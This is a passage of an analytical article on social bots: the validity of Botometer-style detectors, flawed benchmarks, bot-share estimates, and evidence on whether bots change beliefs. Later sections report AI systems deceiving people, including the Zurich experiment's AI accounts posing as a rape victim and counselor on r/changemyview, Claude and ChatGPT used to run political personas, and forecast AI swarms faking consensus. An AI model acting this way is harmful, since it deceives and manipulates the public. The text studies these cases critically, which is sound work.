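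The exact percentages wouldn't apply to other groups, because politicians' accounts are not typical of Twitter and a bot built as a joke may have little in common with one built to deceive. Botometer's developers objected that some German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians above the cutoff and found one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

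In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil ran similar tests on lists of well-known people. With a cutoff of 0.5, Botometer flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa. In April 2018 it flagged 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter, but in May 2019 it flagged only 0.4 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added those accounts to the training data in the meantime. If so, the improvement is weak evidence of how well Botometer classifies people whose accounts were not in its training data.

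### Inspecting published "bots"

A more direct test is to look at accounts that published studies counted as bots. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, most researchers would not share their lists, so the two repeated one study and obtained the data for another.

The first study reported that 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil used Botometer to score the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, and 51.8 percent counted as bots at the first study's cutoff of 0.76. They sorted these 270,572 accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and examined its tweets, its timing and the apps it had used. They found no bots among the 109 accounts. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and they found that Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum. Others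 had been silent for months or years, and six had let a phone game post on their behalf.

The second study, by Dunn and colleagues, had scored 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and flagged 197,971 of them. A sample of every 1,500th flagged account contained 132, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the 121 accounts that remained, 116 belonged to people or organizations and showed no sign of automation. They included a pediatrician in California and a public health officer in Uganda. The other five, one of them a feed of research jobs in the Netherlands, used some automation, but none spread propaganda about vaccines.

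The base-rate calculation makes this result less surprising. If 116 humans out of 121 flagged accounts is typical, Dunn and colleagues counted about 190,000 humans as bots, under 4 percent of the humans they scored. If only a few accounts in a thousand are bots, a detector with that false-positive rate will flag almost only humans.

Gallwitz and Kreil drew somewhat stronger conclusions than their samples allow. They wrote that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties was zero, but a sample of 109 is consistent with up to 2.7 percent of the flagged accounts, or about 7,000, being bots. Bots were also more likely than people to disappear before anybody inspected them, because Twitter permanently suspended millions of automated or spammy accounts every month, according to its 2020 statement *bot or not*. Even if all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine study were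 bots, 88 percent of the flagged accounts would have been human.

Inspectors can also be fooled, as Cresci and colleagues' workers were by the newer spambots. This is some reason to doubt the inspectors' verdicts on the party followers, but little reason to doubt those on the vaccine accounts, because Gallwitz and Kreil traced many of the owners to hospitals and universities under their real names.

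Botometer also wrongly flagged accounts as bots in two other studies. Researchers studying attitudes to masks checked 500 accounts by hand and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of the accounts. In a study of opinions on vaccines, Botometer flagged 68 of 675 accounts, but only one of the 68 was automated.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that this way of estimating the number of bots is circular. Where the scores of bots and humans overlap, the best cutoff depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Among the party followers, lowering the cutoff from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of "bots" from 52 to 67 percent. They conclude that tools like Botometer may have no value for such estimates. That conclusion is too strong in principle, because the correction formula works at any cutoff if the two error rates are known. But error rates can change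 quickly, as when the false-positive rate for members of Congress fell from 47 to 0.4 percent in 13 months. The objection therefore holds unless somebody measures the error rates on a random sample of the population under study.

### Benchmarks that one question can solve

A detector can score 0.95 or more in its developers' tests and still do badly on real accounts. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, attribute this to the benchmarks, the public collections of labeled accounts on which researchers train and test detectors. They trained decision trees limited to four questions in a row and compared them with the best published model for each collection. In seven of the ten collections with a published result, the tree came within five percentage points of that model. The table gives the accuracy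 of both for some of the collections.

| Labeled accounts | Questions | Simple tree | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci and colleagues' spambots | 1 | 98% | 100% |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections | 1 | 97% | 98% |
| TwiBot-20, a collection built outward from well-known users | 1 | 82% | 87% |
| Lee's honeypot accounts | 2 | 91% | 99% |
| Gilani and colleagues' accounts | 3 | 77% | 86% |
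| Accounts with suspicious retweeting patterns | 4 | 71% | 93% |

The questions that separated bots from humans reflected how researchers had gathered the accounts. In Cresci and colleagues' data, asking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" nearly separated the two groups. The genuine users came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, in which software replied to people who used that word. In TwiBot-20, the best single question was whether Twitter had verified the account, and the team that built the dataset had automatically labeled verified accounts human. Among the honeypot accounts, creation date was an important clue, probably because Twitter suspended spammers quickly and few old ones were left to catch.

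Hays and colleagues found that a detector trained on one collection of accounts mostly doesn't work on others, as it would if bots were this easy to recognize. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared, which is 50 percent for guessing. A detector trained on every collection except Gilani and colleagues' scored 78 percent on accounts from the training collections and 52 percent on Gilani and colleagues'. When they left out TwiBot-20 instead, the score fell from 78 to 55 percent. Detectors did work on a few collections they weren't trained on, but these shared accounts or methods with others.

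The main versions of these tests gave the software only three or four numbers per account, such as its follower and tweet counts, so they probably understate how well a richer detector would transfer. BotOrNot, which used 1,150 features, still had an AUROC of 0.85 when it was trained on the honeypot accounts and tested on newer ones. But Hays and colleagues found that even among bots of the same kind, a few questions were enough to tell which collection a bot came from. This is a problem for Botometer's strategy of adding more collections and training a separate classifier for each kind of bot.

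Detectors that learned from different accounts disagree, as one would expect. Hays and colleagues cite a comparison by Martini and colleagues, who applied Botometer, a tool called Tweetbotornot and a rule that treats very active accounts as automated to 122,884 accounts in political discussions in five Western democracies. All three methods found bots in every discussion, but their estimates of how many differed greatly. At least two of the estimates must therefore be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, since tools can make the same mistakes.

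Sometimes detection tools produce different kinds of results. *Insights into elections*, a study of the 2018 US midterms, used Botometer, DeBot and Bot-hunter on the same conversation. For Botometer and Bot-hunter, the researchers had to choose a cutoff score. For DeBot, they looked up accounts in an archive of bots it had already found, so an account missing from the archive might be human or one that DeBot had never examined.

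### How Botometer's authors reply

In *Botometer 101*, Yang and colleagues answer that many of the failures come from misusing the scores. They repeat that a score is not a probability, and they advise researchers to compare the whole distribution of scores in two groups instead of counting the accounts above a cutoff. They show that cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7 can lead to opposite results, because one group can have more accounts above 0.5 while the other has more above 0.7. They advise researchers who need a cutoff to validate it on their own data. They also accuse critics of cherry-picking misclassified accounts.

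That accusation may be fair for lists of Nobel laureates and news agency staff, since anyone can search for groups that a detector handles badly. It doesn't apply to a sample of every 1,500th account from a published study's own list.

The advice to compare distributions is also disputed. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser built several mixtures of accounts, each with 15 percent bots, and the distributions of scores still differed because Botometer scores some groups of people higher than others. Higher scores in one sample can therefore mean more bots or just different people. Comparing distributions makes most sense when the people in both samples are alike, for instance in their language and how often they post.

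Both sides favor labeling accounts by hand. Botometer's developers wrote in *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* that the best solution is still to label bots and humans in the setting under study and train a classifier on them, though they concede this is often not feasible. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking every flagged account, or a random sample if there are too many.

People can label accounts quickly. The volunteers who labeled accounts for Varol and colleagues took about 35 seconds on each, so one person could label 1,000 in about ten hours. If 5 percent of a population were bots, a random sample of 1,000 with perfect labels would measure that share to within about 1.4 percentage points.

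The labels people give accounts aren't perfect either. Two of Varol and colleagues' volunteers agreed about an account only 75 percent of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.41, where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agreed. Labelers have a false-positive rate too, and if they wrongly call 5 percent of people bots, a hand count will find at least 5 percent bots in any group of accounts. Labels are more trustworthy when they come from outside evidence, such as a hospital's staff page or an operator's confession.

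### Accounts that are partly human

All these tests put accounts into two classes, but a cyborg account belongs to neither. Grimme and colleagues tested BotOrNot on the Twitter bots they had built. People wrote the bots' posts, and software handled the following, posting and pauses. The 27 bots that stayed active scored between 0.37 and 0.60 and averaged 0.48. A cutoff of 0.5 would have caught 11 of them, and the cutoff of 0.76 from the German election study would have caught none.

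Grimme and colleagues concluded that detectors cannot significantly distinguish such accounts from people, but their own comparison gave mixed results. They also scored about 1,200 accounts from a random sample of Twitter's traffic and a separate sample of German users. The bots' overall scores were significantly higher than those of both groups. BotOrNot could not separate the bots from ordinary German users by their scores for friends, network and timing, the features that the bot software had been designed to imitate. The bots' scores for grammar and profile did stand out, the latter mainly because the accounts were new.

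So someone who already knew which accounts were in the group could detect the bots collectively, but a verdict on any single account would have been close to chance. Older accounts would probably have been even harder to detect. A cyborg account's score is also hard to interpret even when the detector works well, because 0.48 could mean that software produces about half of the account's activity or that the detector can't distinguish software from a person.

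### How many bots are there?

Estimates of the number of bots on Twitter differ in what they count as well as in how they count it:

| Population | Period | Reported share of bots |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's users, according to the company | 2014 | 5–8.5% |
| English-language accounts that posted daily (Varol and colleagues) | 2015–16 | 9–15% |
| Followers of German parties | 2017 | 9.9% |
| Followers of the same parties who had ever tweeted (Gallwitz and Kreil's repeat) | 2019 | 51.8% |
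| Accounts that tweeted about vaccines | 2017–19 | 3.9% |
| Twitter's "monetizable" users, according to the company | 2022 | Under 5% |

Every estimate in the table that didn't come from Twitter used some version of Botometer. A Pew Research Center study also used it, and reported that automated accounts had posted two thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. That figure is a share of tweets, not of accounts, and a few busy news feeds can post many links.

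The best-known estimate, from Varol and colleagues, is that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. They monitored about a tenth of public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the roughly 14 million English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times during those months. They scored these accounts with several versions of the detector, choosing for each the cutoff that made the fewest errors on labeled accounts. The version trained only on honeypot accounts gave 9 percent, and the one trained only on the volunteers' labels gave up to 15 percent.

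The range therefore reflects a choice of training data, not a margin of error. The detector's mistakes could account for much of the estimated 9 to 15 percent. Varol and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 15 percent on the labeled accounts, and at that rate the detector would flag 15 percent of a population with no bots. The true rate was probably lower, because the labeled accounts overrepresented borderline cases. After adjusting for that, they put the original detector's accuracy at 86 percent. But if 9 to 15 percent of accounts were bots, calling every account human would have been right 85 to 91 percent of the time. Some bots may also have been missed, because sophisticated ones could have fooled the volunteers, which is why Varol and colleagues considered even the 15 percent estimate of bots conservative.

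The share of bots on Twitter became a business dispute in 2022, after Elon Musk agreed to buy the company. Twitter said that bots made up less than 5 percent of its monetizable users, roughly those it could show ads to. Musk claimed that the share was much higher and, according to *You are a Bot!* (2023), tried to use the disagreement to end the deal. He completed the purchase that October. Both sides had a financial interest in the answer, and outsiders couldn't check Twitter's count because the company didn't publish its detection methods.

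Varol and colleagues' figure did not refute Twitter's, although people often contrast the two. Suppose 14 million of a platform's 200 million users post every day, including all of its 2 million bots. Bots are then about 14 percent of daily posters but 1 percent of users. A reader of the feed would care more about the share of daily posters, and an advertiser about the share of users.

### Counting after 2023

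Outside researchers could have this debate only because Twitter let them collect data cheaply. Varol and colleagues needed its stream of tweets, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's program requested thousands of accounts a day, and Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the follower lists of seven parties. In 2023 Twitter ended free access and began charging $100 a month for basic access, and such studies became expensive or impossible to repeat.

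Older datasets are also becoming harder to reuse. To respect users' privacy and Twitter's rules, researchers often published only account numbers, which others could use to download the accounts again. Hays and colleagues had to leave out the dataset that Varol and colleagues' volunteers had labeled, because the public version contained only these numbers. Anyone who wants to recheck the labels behind the 15 percent estimate faces the same obstacle.

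Researchers have few new measurements to cite, so they keep repeating the old one. In 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues, who built TRACE-Bot, wrote in the present tense that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts show bot-like characteristics. That figure dates from 2015 and 2016, before Musk's ownership, paid data access and language-model bots, and it covers only English-language accounts that posted about once a day or more.

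In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) followed 3,389 bots from 2005 to 2025. They found the bots through two websites that collect users' "good bot" and "bad bot" replies, and kept accounts with at least ten votes. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced charges for its API. Bots' posts dropped to almost nothing just after the charges began in July 2023, and recovered only partly.

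The decline may be partly an artifact, because one of the two websites operated only from 2020 to 2023 and recent bots have had less time to collect ten votes. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably undercount covert bots, which may disappear before they reach ten votes. The votes are a reasonable guide to bots that people recognize but would be a poor guide to hidden ones. *You are a Bot!* likewise warns against treating accusations on Twitter as ground truth. Dividing 3,389 by Reddit's 500 million registered users would give the share of accounts that users have publicly recognized as bots, 0.0007 percent, which is almost useless for estimating the share that are bots.

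The number of bots also doesn't indicate how much they post. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the study combined.

Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, makes its stream of public posts freely available, so a researcher could draw a random sample there much as Varol and colleagues did on Twitter. Sampling would be easier than on X, but it would be just as hard to tell which accounts are bots.

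Estimates of how much text AI systems write don't show how many accounts are bots. AutoModerator is a bot, but it mostly posts messages that human moderators wrote. Yang and Menczer sampled accounts that had posted a telltale ChatGPT phrase, and about three quarters of them seemed to belong to people. If a fifth of a platform's users had a chatbot write their posts, and everyone posted equally often, a perfect text detector would label 20 percent of posts as AI-written even if there were no bots. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore use text scores only as supporting evidence about an account.

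## Do bots change what people believe and discuss?

Even an exact count of bots would not show whether they affect anybody. For a bot to change an opinion or a vote, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The bot posts something.
2. The platform or other users spread the post.
3. People see it.
4. People respond, for instance by reposting it or arguing with it.
5. Some of them change an opinion or a vote.

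A bot's post can be published without being seen by people, and seen without changing what they believe or do. Other bots may be its only audience, and a person who reposts a claim may have believed it for years. In an invented example, a campaign's posts appear in the feeds of 10 million people, a fifth of them notice the posts, one in 20 of those is undecided, and one in 100 of the undecided changes their vote. The campaign then moves 1,000 votes. Real reports of how many people a campaign "reached" usually count only those whose feeds included the posts, the equivalent of the 10 million here.

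Researchers know most about the early steps of bot influence, because they can count posts and reposts from outside the platform. To find out whether bots changed someone's opinion, they have to ask that person at least twice and know what the person saw in between.

### Ways a bot could have an effect

Ferrara and colleagues think the new danger is false popularity, because bots can make a claim look widely endorsed whether or not it is true. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that people are 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is true. Five independent endorsements raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88 percent. If one operator runs all five accounts, they count as one endorsement at most, and the probability should be no higher than 60 percent. If the operator would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the probability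 should stay at 50 percent. Counting endorsements is reasonable, but the reader mistakenly assumes that the accounts are independent. Bots can therefore make a claim seem more likely without a persuasive argument.

In Ferrara and colleagues' most striking example, part of the bots' audience was automated. In 2014, bots made it look as if there was a sustained discussion about a small technology company called Cynk. Trading programs that followed social media began buying its shares, and its market value rose about 200-fold, to $5 billion, before analysts noticed and trading stopped. The fake discussion seems to have led to real purchases and a higher share price, but the account comes from press reports, which can't show how much of the rise the bots caused.

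Bots can also repost a link within seconds of its appearance, making the post seem to be catching on already, both to people and to ranking software.

A bot with few followers can try to reach more people by mentioning or replying to an influential user, who may then share the message. The fox8 bots averaged 74 followers, so it would take about 13,500 of them to match the follower count of one account with a million.

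Flooding can work even if nobody believes the bots. In *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2015) studied a network of Twitter bots that posted about Syria, classifying about 3,000 Arabic and English tweets by hand. According to Ferrara and colleagues, the network was active for 35 weeks, and the analysis suggests that its bots served less to pass for people than to draw attention to irrelevant information. They call this "smoke screening".

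Suppose people post 100 messages an hour under a protest's hashtag and bots add 300 about something else. Someone who reads 14 posts, the average number of stops per session in Qiu and colleagues' Tumblr data, will see only three or four about the protest. A few accounts can produce that many messages. *AI-driven disinformation*, a 2025 review, cites research in which bots were up to 66 times as active as ordinary users. In some heated discussions, they made up less than 1 percent of participants but wrote nearly a third of the content.

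The last mechanism is one-to-one persuasion, in which a bot replies to a particular person and answers their objections.

### Do bots decide what spreads?

The best-known estimate is that bots wrote about a fifth of the tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (Bessi and Ferrara, 2016) is the source of this figure. Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets by 2.8 million accounts between September 16 and October 21, 2016. Twitter's limits kept them from scoring every account, so they ran BotOrNot on the 50,000 most active, which had posted about 60 percent of the tweets. The detector gave 7,183 of these accounts a score above 0.5. Assuming similar proportions among the other accounts, they estimated that 400,000 bots had posted 3.8 million tweets, or 19 percent of the total.

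That assumption is doubtful. The 7,183 accounts posted 2.3 million tweets, or 11 percent of the total. The other 393,000 or so supposed bots would have posted the remaining 1.5 million, fewer than four each in five weeks, which is few for accounts that are supposed to post constantly. Even the 11 percent depends on a disputed detector. BotOrNot flagged 14 percent of the 50,000 accounts, and in Varol and colleagues' tests a version of it wrongly flagged 15 percent of human accounts as bots, though those tests included many borderline cases.

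Bessi and Ferrara also found that people replied to other people about ten times as often as to bots, but retweeted bots about as much as they retweeted people. So the bots of 2016 seem to have been poor at conversation but better at spreading material. During the televised debates, people's tweets surged to between 60,000 and 80,000 an hour while bots' tweets peaked at about 10,000, so bots made up a smaller share of the discussion when the most people were following it.

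Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, studied 13.6 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017 that linked to 389,569 articles on 120 websites that journalists and fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. Botometer labeled 6 percent of a random sample of the accounts as bots, and these posted 31 percent of the tweets. The sample had only 915 accounts, so the 31 percent appears to be based on about 55 of them, and a few very busy accounts could have changed it considerably. Among the 961 accounts that shared the most links, 33 percent scored as bots.

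Shao and colleagues report evidence for several of the mechanisms above:

- Accounts with high bot scores were most common in the first few seconds after somebody first tweeted an article.
- They tended to mention users with more followers than other accounts did. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim about illegal votes.
- People retweeted bots' links to these articles almost as much as they retweeted other people's.

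The evidence for early amplification is the weakest, because Shao and colleagues looked only at the 1,000 most viral stories. If bots promoted thousands of other stories just as quickly and those did not spread, the early promotion may not have helped. Many websites also use software to tweet each article on publication, which would put automated accounts among the first to post almost any article.

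Shao and colleagues also simulated removing accounts from the retweet network. Removing the small percentage with the highest bot scores almost eliminated the links to unreliable sites. The simulation assumes that nobody else would have posted those links, so it probably overstates what a platform could achieve by removing these accounts.

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced how claims rated by six fact-checking organizations spread through about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people. False claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true claims took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Bots sped up true and false claims equally, so Vosoughi and colleagues attribute the difference to people. They suggest that people shared false claims more partly because those claims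 were more novel, differing more from what users had recently seen.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose people share a true claim 100 times and a false one 170 times, and bots then double both. The false claim still leads by 70 percent, and bots explain none of that lead, yet they account for half of all the shares. Vosoughi and colleagues asked why falsehood spreads more than truth, while Shao and colleagues asked who spreads links from unreliable sites. Shao and colleagues add that Vosoughi's team studied only fact-checked stories and didn't consider bots that repost links people posted first.

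Both teams used Botometer, but its errors affect the two results differently. Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots sped up true and false claims equally, but bots would also appear to do this if a detector labeled accounts at random. Random labels would not normally produce Shao and colleagues' result, in which the 6 percent of accounts labeled as bots were responsible for 31 percent of tweets. A detector that gave high scores to busy accounts could, but Shao and colleagues found that Botometer's scores were unrelated to activity. The busy accounts could still have been people, since some people post all day.

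### Two studies of one referendum

On October 1, 2017, Catalonia held an independence referendum that Spain considered illegal, and police used force to stop people from voting. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, analyzed about 3.6 million tweets from the days around the vote. They attributed 23.6 percent of all posts and 38.8 percent of replies to bots. People were on average 1.8 times as central in the network as bots, which were on its edge but aimed their activity at well-connected people. In the group that supported independence, bots passed on mostly negative messages, and only bots linked certain ideas to a hashtag meaning "they are beasts".

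The title of Stella and colleagues' paper claims that bots increased people's exposure to inflammatory content, but the data cover only what bots posted and whom they addressed, not what anyone read. The paper found that bots largely promoted headlines and messages from prominent human accounts, with the same mood as people's own posts. Much of the anger that bots passed on would have existed without them, because the posts came on a day of police violence.

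Stella and colleagues' bot labels are also questionable. Their own classifier, which used ten pieces of profile data, labeled nearly a third of accounts as bots. In their tests, it caught 99 percent of bots but wrongly flagged 12 percent of people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the share of bots to about a quarter, and the error rates may have been worse on Catalan tweets. The accounts labeled as bots also followed the same daily rhythm as people, so either they imitated people well or many of them were people.

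González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, returned to the Catalan referendum and added the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement that began in late 2018. They compared three groups of Twitter accounts:

| Group | Share of accounts | How often others retweeted them |
|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts with bot-like behavior, such as news outlets, journalists and public figures | Under 1% | By far the most |
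| Unverified bots | About 40% | Slightly more than people |
| People | About 60% | Least |

The differences remained after González-Bailón and De Domenico allowed for how many followers each account had. They also compared the news outlets that Twitter users retweeted with the ones people visited on the web. The lists differed a good deal, but bots weren't the reason, because outlets that did better on Twitter got more retweets from both people and bots.

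A figure of 40 percent bots is hard to believe, and González-Bailón and De Domenico warn that their classifier may do worse on accounts unlike those it was trained on. Mistaking many ordinary people for bots would help explain why the two groups got similar attention. The comparison with verified accounts is more reliable, since Twitter decided who was verified. A trusted account can do more damage than most bots. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that an explosion had injured President Obama. According to Vosoughi and colleagues, the tweet wiped out $130 billion in stock value.

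Neither study of the referendum could show whether anyone's opinion changed, and González-Bailón and De Domenico say so. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) goes a little further. It examined Twitter discussions about the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion and found that bots made activists' messages more negative but didn't make the activists less active. This result also relies on a bot detector, and people can write more negative tweets without changing their minds.

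### Did Russian accounts change votes?

The best test of the last step concerns a campaign run mainly by people. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016 and after the November election. The respondents let the researchers collect the tweets of every account they followed, about 1.2 billion in all. The researchers did not need a detector because Twitter had published a list of accounts from foreign influence campaigns, though it never explained in detail how it identified them.

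On average, respondents had about four posts a day from Russian accounts in their feeds in the last month before the election. They had 106 a day from national news media and 35 from politicians. The average is misleading, however, because 1 percent of respondents received 70 percent of the Russian posts and 10 percent received 98 percent. The totals that Eady and colleagues report imply roughly the following:

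| Respondents | Number of people | Russian posts per person over eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 15 | 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 1,400 |
| Everyone else | 1,346 | 10 |

Nine in ten respondents had about ten Russian posts in their feeds between spring and Election Day, and may not have seen them all. Most of the posts appeared because someone the respondent followed had retweeted them. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, and most strong Republicans were going to vote for Trump anyway.

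Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move toward Trump on eight issues, such as the border wall, and did not come to see the candidates as further apart. The estimated effect of the Russian campaign on voting for Trump among respondents was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

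At the top of that interval, 0.78 percent of American adults on Twitter would have switched from Clinton to Trump. Only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter, so if everyone voted at the same rate, Trump's margin among all voters would have risen by about 0.33 points. That is not enough to decide Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, which he won by about 0.7 and 0.8 points in 2016.

The study may have missed an effect because the posts weren't assigned at random, and people who received many may have differed in ways that hid it. The 15 most exposed people also strongly influence the estimates. The study covers only one platform and would miss any effect that worked through journalists or conversations with friends. Eady and colleagues suggest the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which encouraged doubts about the election.

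The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Automated accounts posted a great deal of political material, and people shared some of it. But much of it repeated what people were already saying, and the one campaign that researchers studied for its effect on voting mostly reached people who agreed with it.

### Language-model bots that argue

The accounts discussed so far mostly reposted content or relied on human writers. A language-model bot can hold a conversation with each person it addresses, and an experiment on Reddit showed what that might look like.

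On the forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta". In April 2025, the moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for about four months, beginning in November 2024. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments, using accounts that sometimes claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counselor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

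The researchers tried three versions. The first gave the language model only the post. The second also gave it a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their past posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A draft of the results reported that 17, 18 and 9 percent of these versions' comments, respectively, earned deltas, compared with about 3 percent for human users. It also reported that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

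The draft is weak evidence that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. The researchers did not assign human and AI replies to posts at random, and the human figure presumably includes hurried and late replies. Users award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. The forum's rules also forbid users to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith, so some may have been suspicious without saying so. Still, the lack of accusations suggests that a convincing account can go unchallenged for months, even among people who read replies closely.

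Critics condemned the experiment mainly because its subjects had not agreed to take part. The researchers had also known that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. Inventing a history of rape to win an argument seemed especially cruel, since real victims read and posted there. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make legal demands. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

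Other researchers have measured persuasion with people who agreed to take part. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue added up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than tailoring arguments to the individual, consistent with the nearly equal results of 17 and 18 percent on Reddit. The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

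In the same month, another team reported in *Nature* that a conversation with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, and today's models are more capable than those in either study.

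The participants in such experiments, however, had agreed to talk with the model and gave it several minutes of attention. On a real platform, a bot first has to get a stranger to read its reply and answer. If one person in 100 who saw a bot's reply went on to have a real conversation with it, and that conversation moved them 4 points, the average shift among those who saw the reply would be 0.04 points. An operator could try to compensate by posting millions of replies, but that would increase the risk of discovery. The Reddit experiment avoided most of this difficulty because the users had asked for counterarguments.

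### What operators have already done

Documented campaigns show that operators have adopted language models, but provide much less evidence on whether the models changed anyone's mind. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies in character and decided when an account should like, repost or comment on a real user's post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. That doesn't prove the service failed, because it seems to have valued long-term relationships over sudden popularity.

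In June 2025, OpenAI reported that a campaign it traced to a marketing company in the Philippines had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short political comments for TikTok and Facebook. Faking popularity is an old tactic, but ChatGPT made the comments cheaper to write. OpenAI was reporting on its own customers and did not measure what readers thought.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the main audience of the "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Russian websites, is the software that collects text for training language models. They report that the network copies articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. If they are right, the operators hope that people will later hear their claims from a chatbot.

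### AI swarms and faked consensus

Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 about what may come next. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Such agents could join a community, take part for months and only gradually promote a view.

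They worry most about faked consensus, which they call synthetic consensus. An old botnet repeats one message many times, and readers or software may notice the copying. A swarm could present the same view as the opinion of a nurse, a retired soldier and a student, each with a different reason and a long history of ordinary posts. In the example with five endorsements, the reader wrongly assumed that the accounts were independent, and a swarm would make that assumption much harder to question. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* points out that faked consensus could influence people even when they dispute the individual claims, so a swarm would only have to lie about who was speaking.

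Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" and distinguish them from documented trends. Taking their main points one at a time:

| Claim | Evidence or forecast? |
|---|---|
| Bots repeat messages to make a view look popular | Evidence: older botnets already do this |
| Language models can change people's beliefs | Evidence, but from experiments with willing participants |
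| Campaigns use AI-made material in elections | Evidence: deepfakes appeared in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US in 2024 |
| Operators flood the web to influence future language models | Evidence of attempts; the effect on people is a forecast |
| Thousands of AI personas coordinate in real time with little oversight | Forecast; the service that Anthropic described was smaller, and had human clients directing it |
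| Swarms run millions of small experiments to find what persuades | Forecast |
| Faked consensus changes norms and opinions across a population | Forecast, which depends on how platforms rank posts |
| Manufactured doubt leads citizens to accept a postponed election | Forecast, and the most speculative |

Schroeder and colleagues interpret Eady and colleagues' result as evidence of the limits of human labor, since paid bloggers were expensive and slow and could not test thousands of variations. These limits explain part of the small effect. Ten times as many Russian posts would have meant about 40 a day in the average feed, slightly more than politicians supplied. But if the extra posts had gone to the same 15 of 1,496 people, almost everyone else would still have seen very few.

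The forecast depends largely on whether swarms can reach people who don't already agree with them. An agent that spends months in a gardening group might reach them, because the group's members didn't join for politics and have no reason to discount its views. But Schroeder and colleagues note that people may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets, which would leave swarms with a smaller audience. Platforms also have a financial reason to intervene before users leave, although Schroeder and colleagues expect them to limit swarms rather than remove them.

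They propose testing defenses by releasing AI agents into simulated social networks. A simulation can show whether a detector can identify a swarm, but it is much weaker evidence about persuasion because the simulated voters are also software. Measuring persuasion would take a design like Eady and colleagues', with repeated surveys linked to what each person saw, and a way to tell which accounts in their feeds belonged to the swarm.

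## What happens when people doubt that others are human?

People who know that bots can pass for humans can start to doubt real people. Even attentive judges make this mistake. Whenever an interrogator in Jones and Bergen's games picked GPT-4.5 as the human, they also mistook a real person for the machine. On social media the doubt is also convenient, because someone who decides that an opponent is a bot no longer has to answer the opponent's argument.

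### How "bot" became an insult

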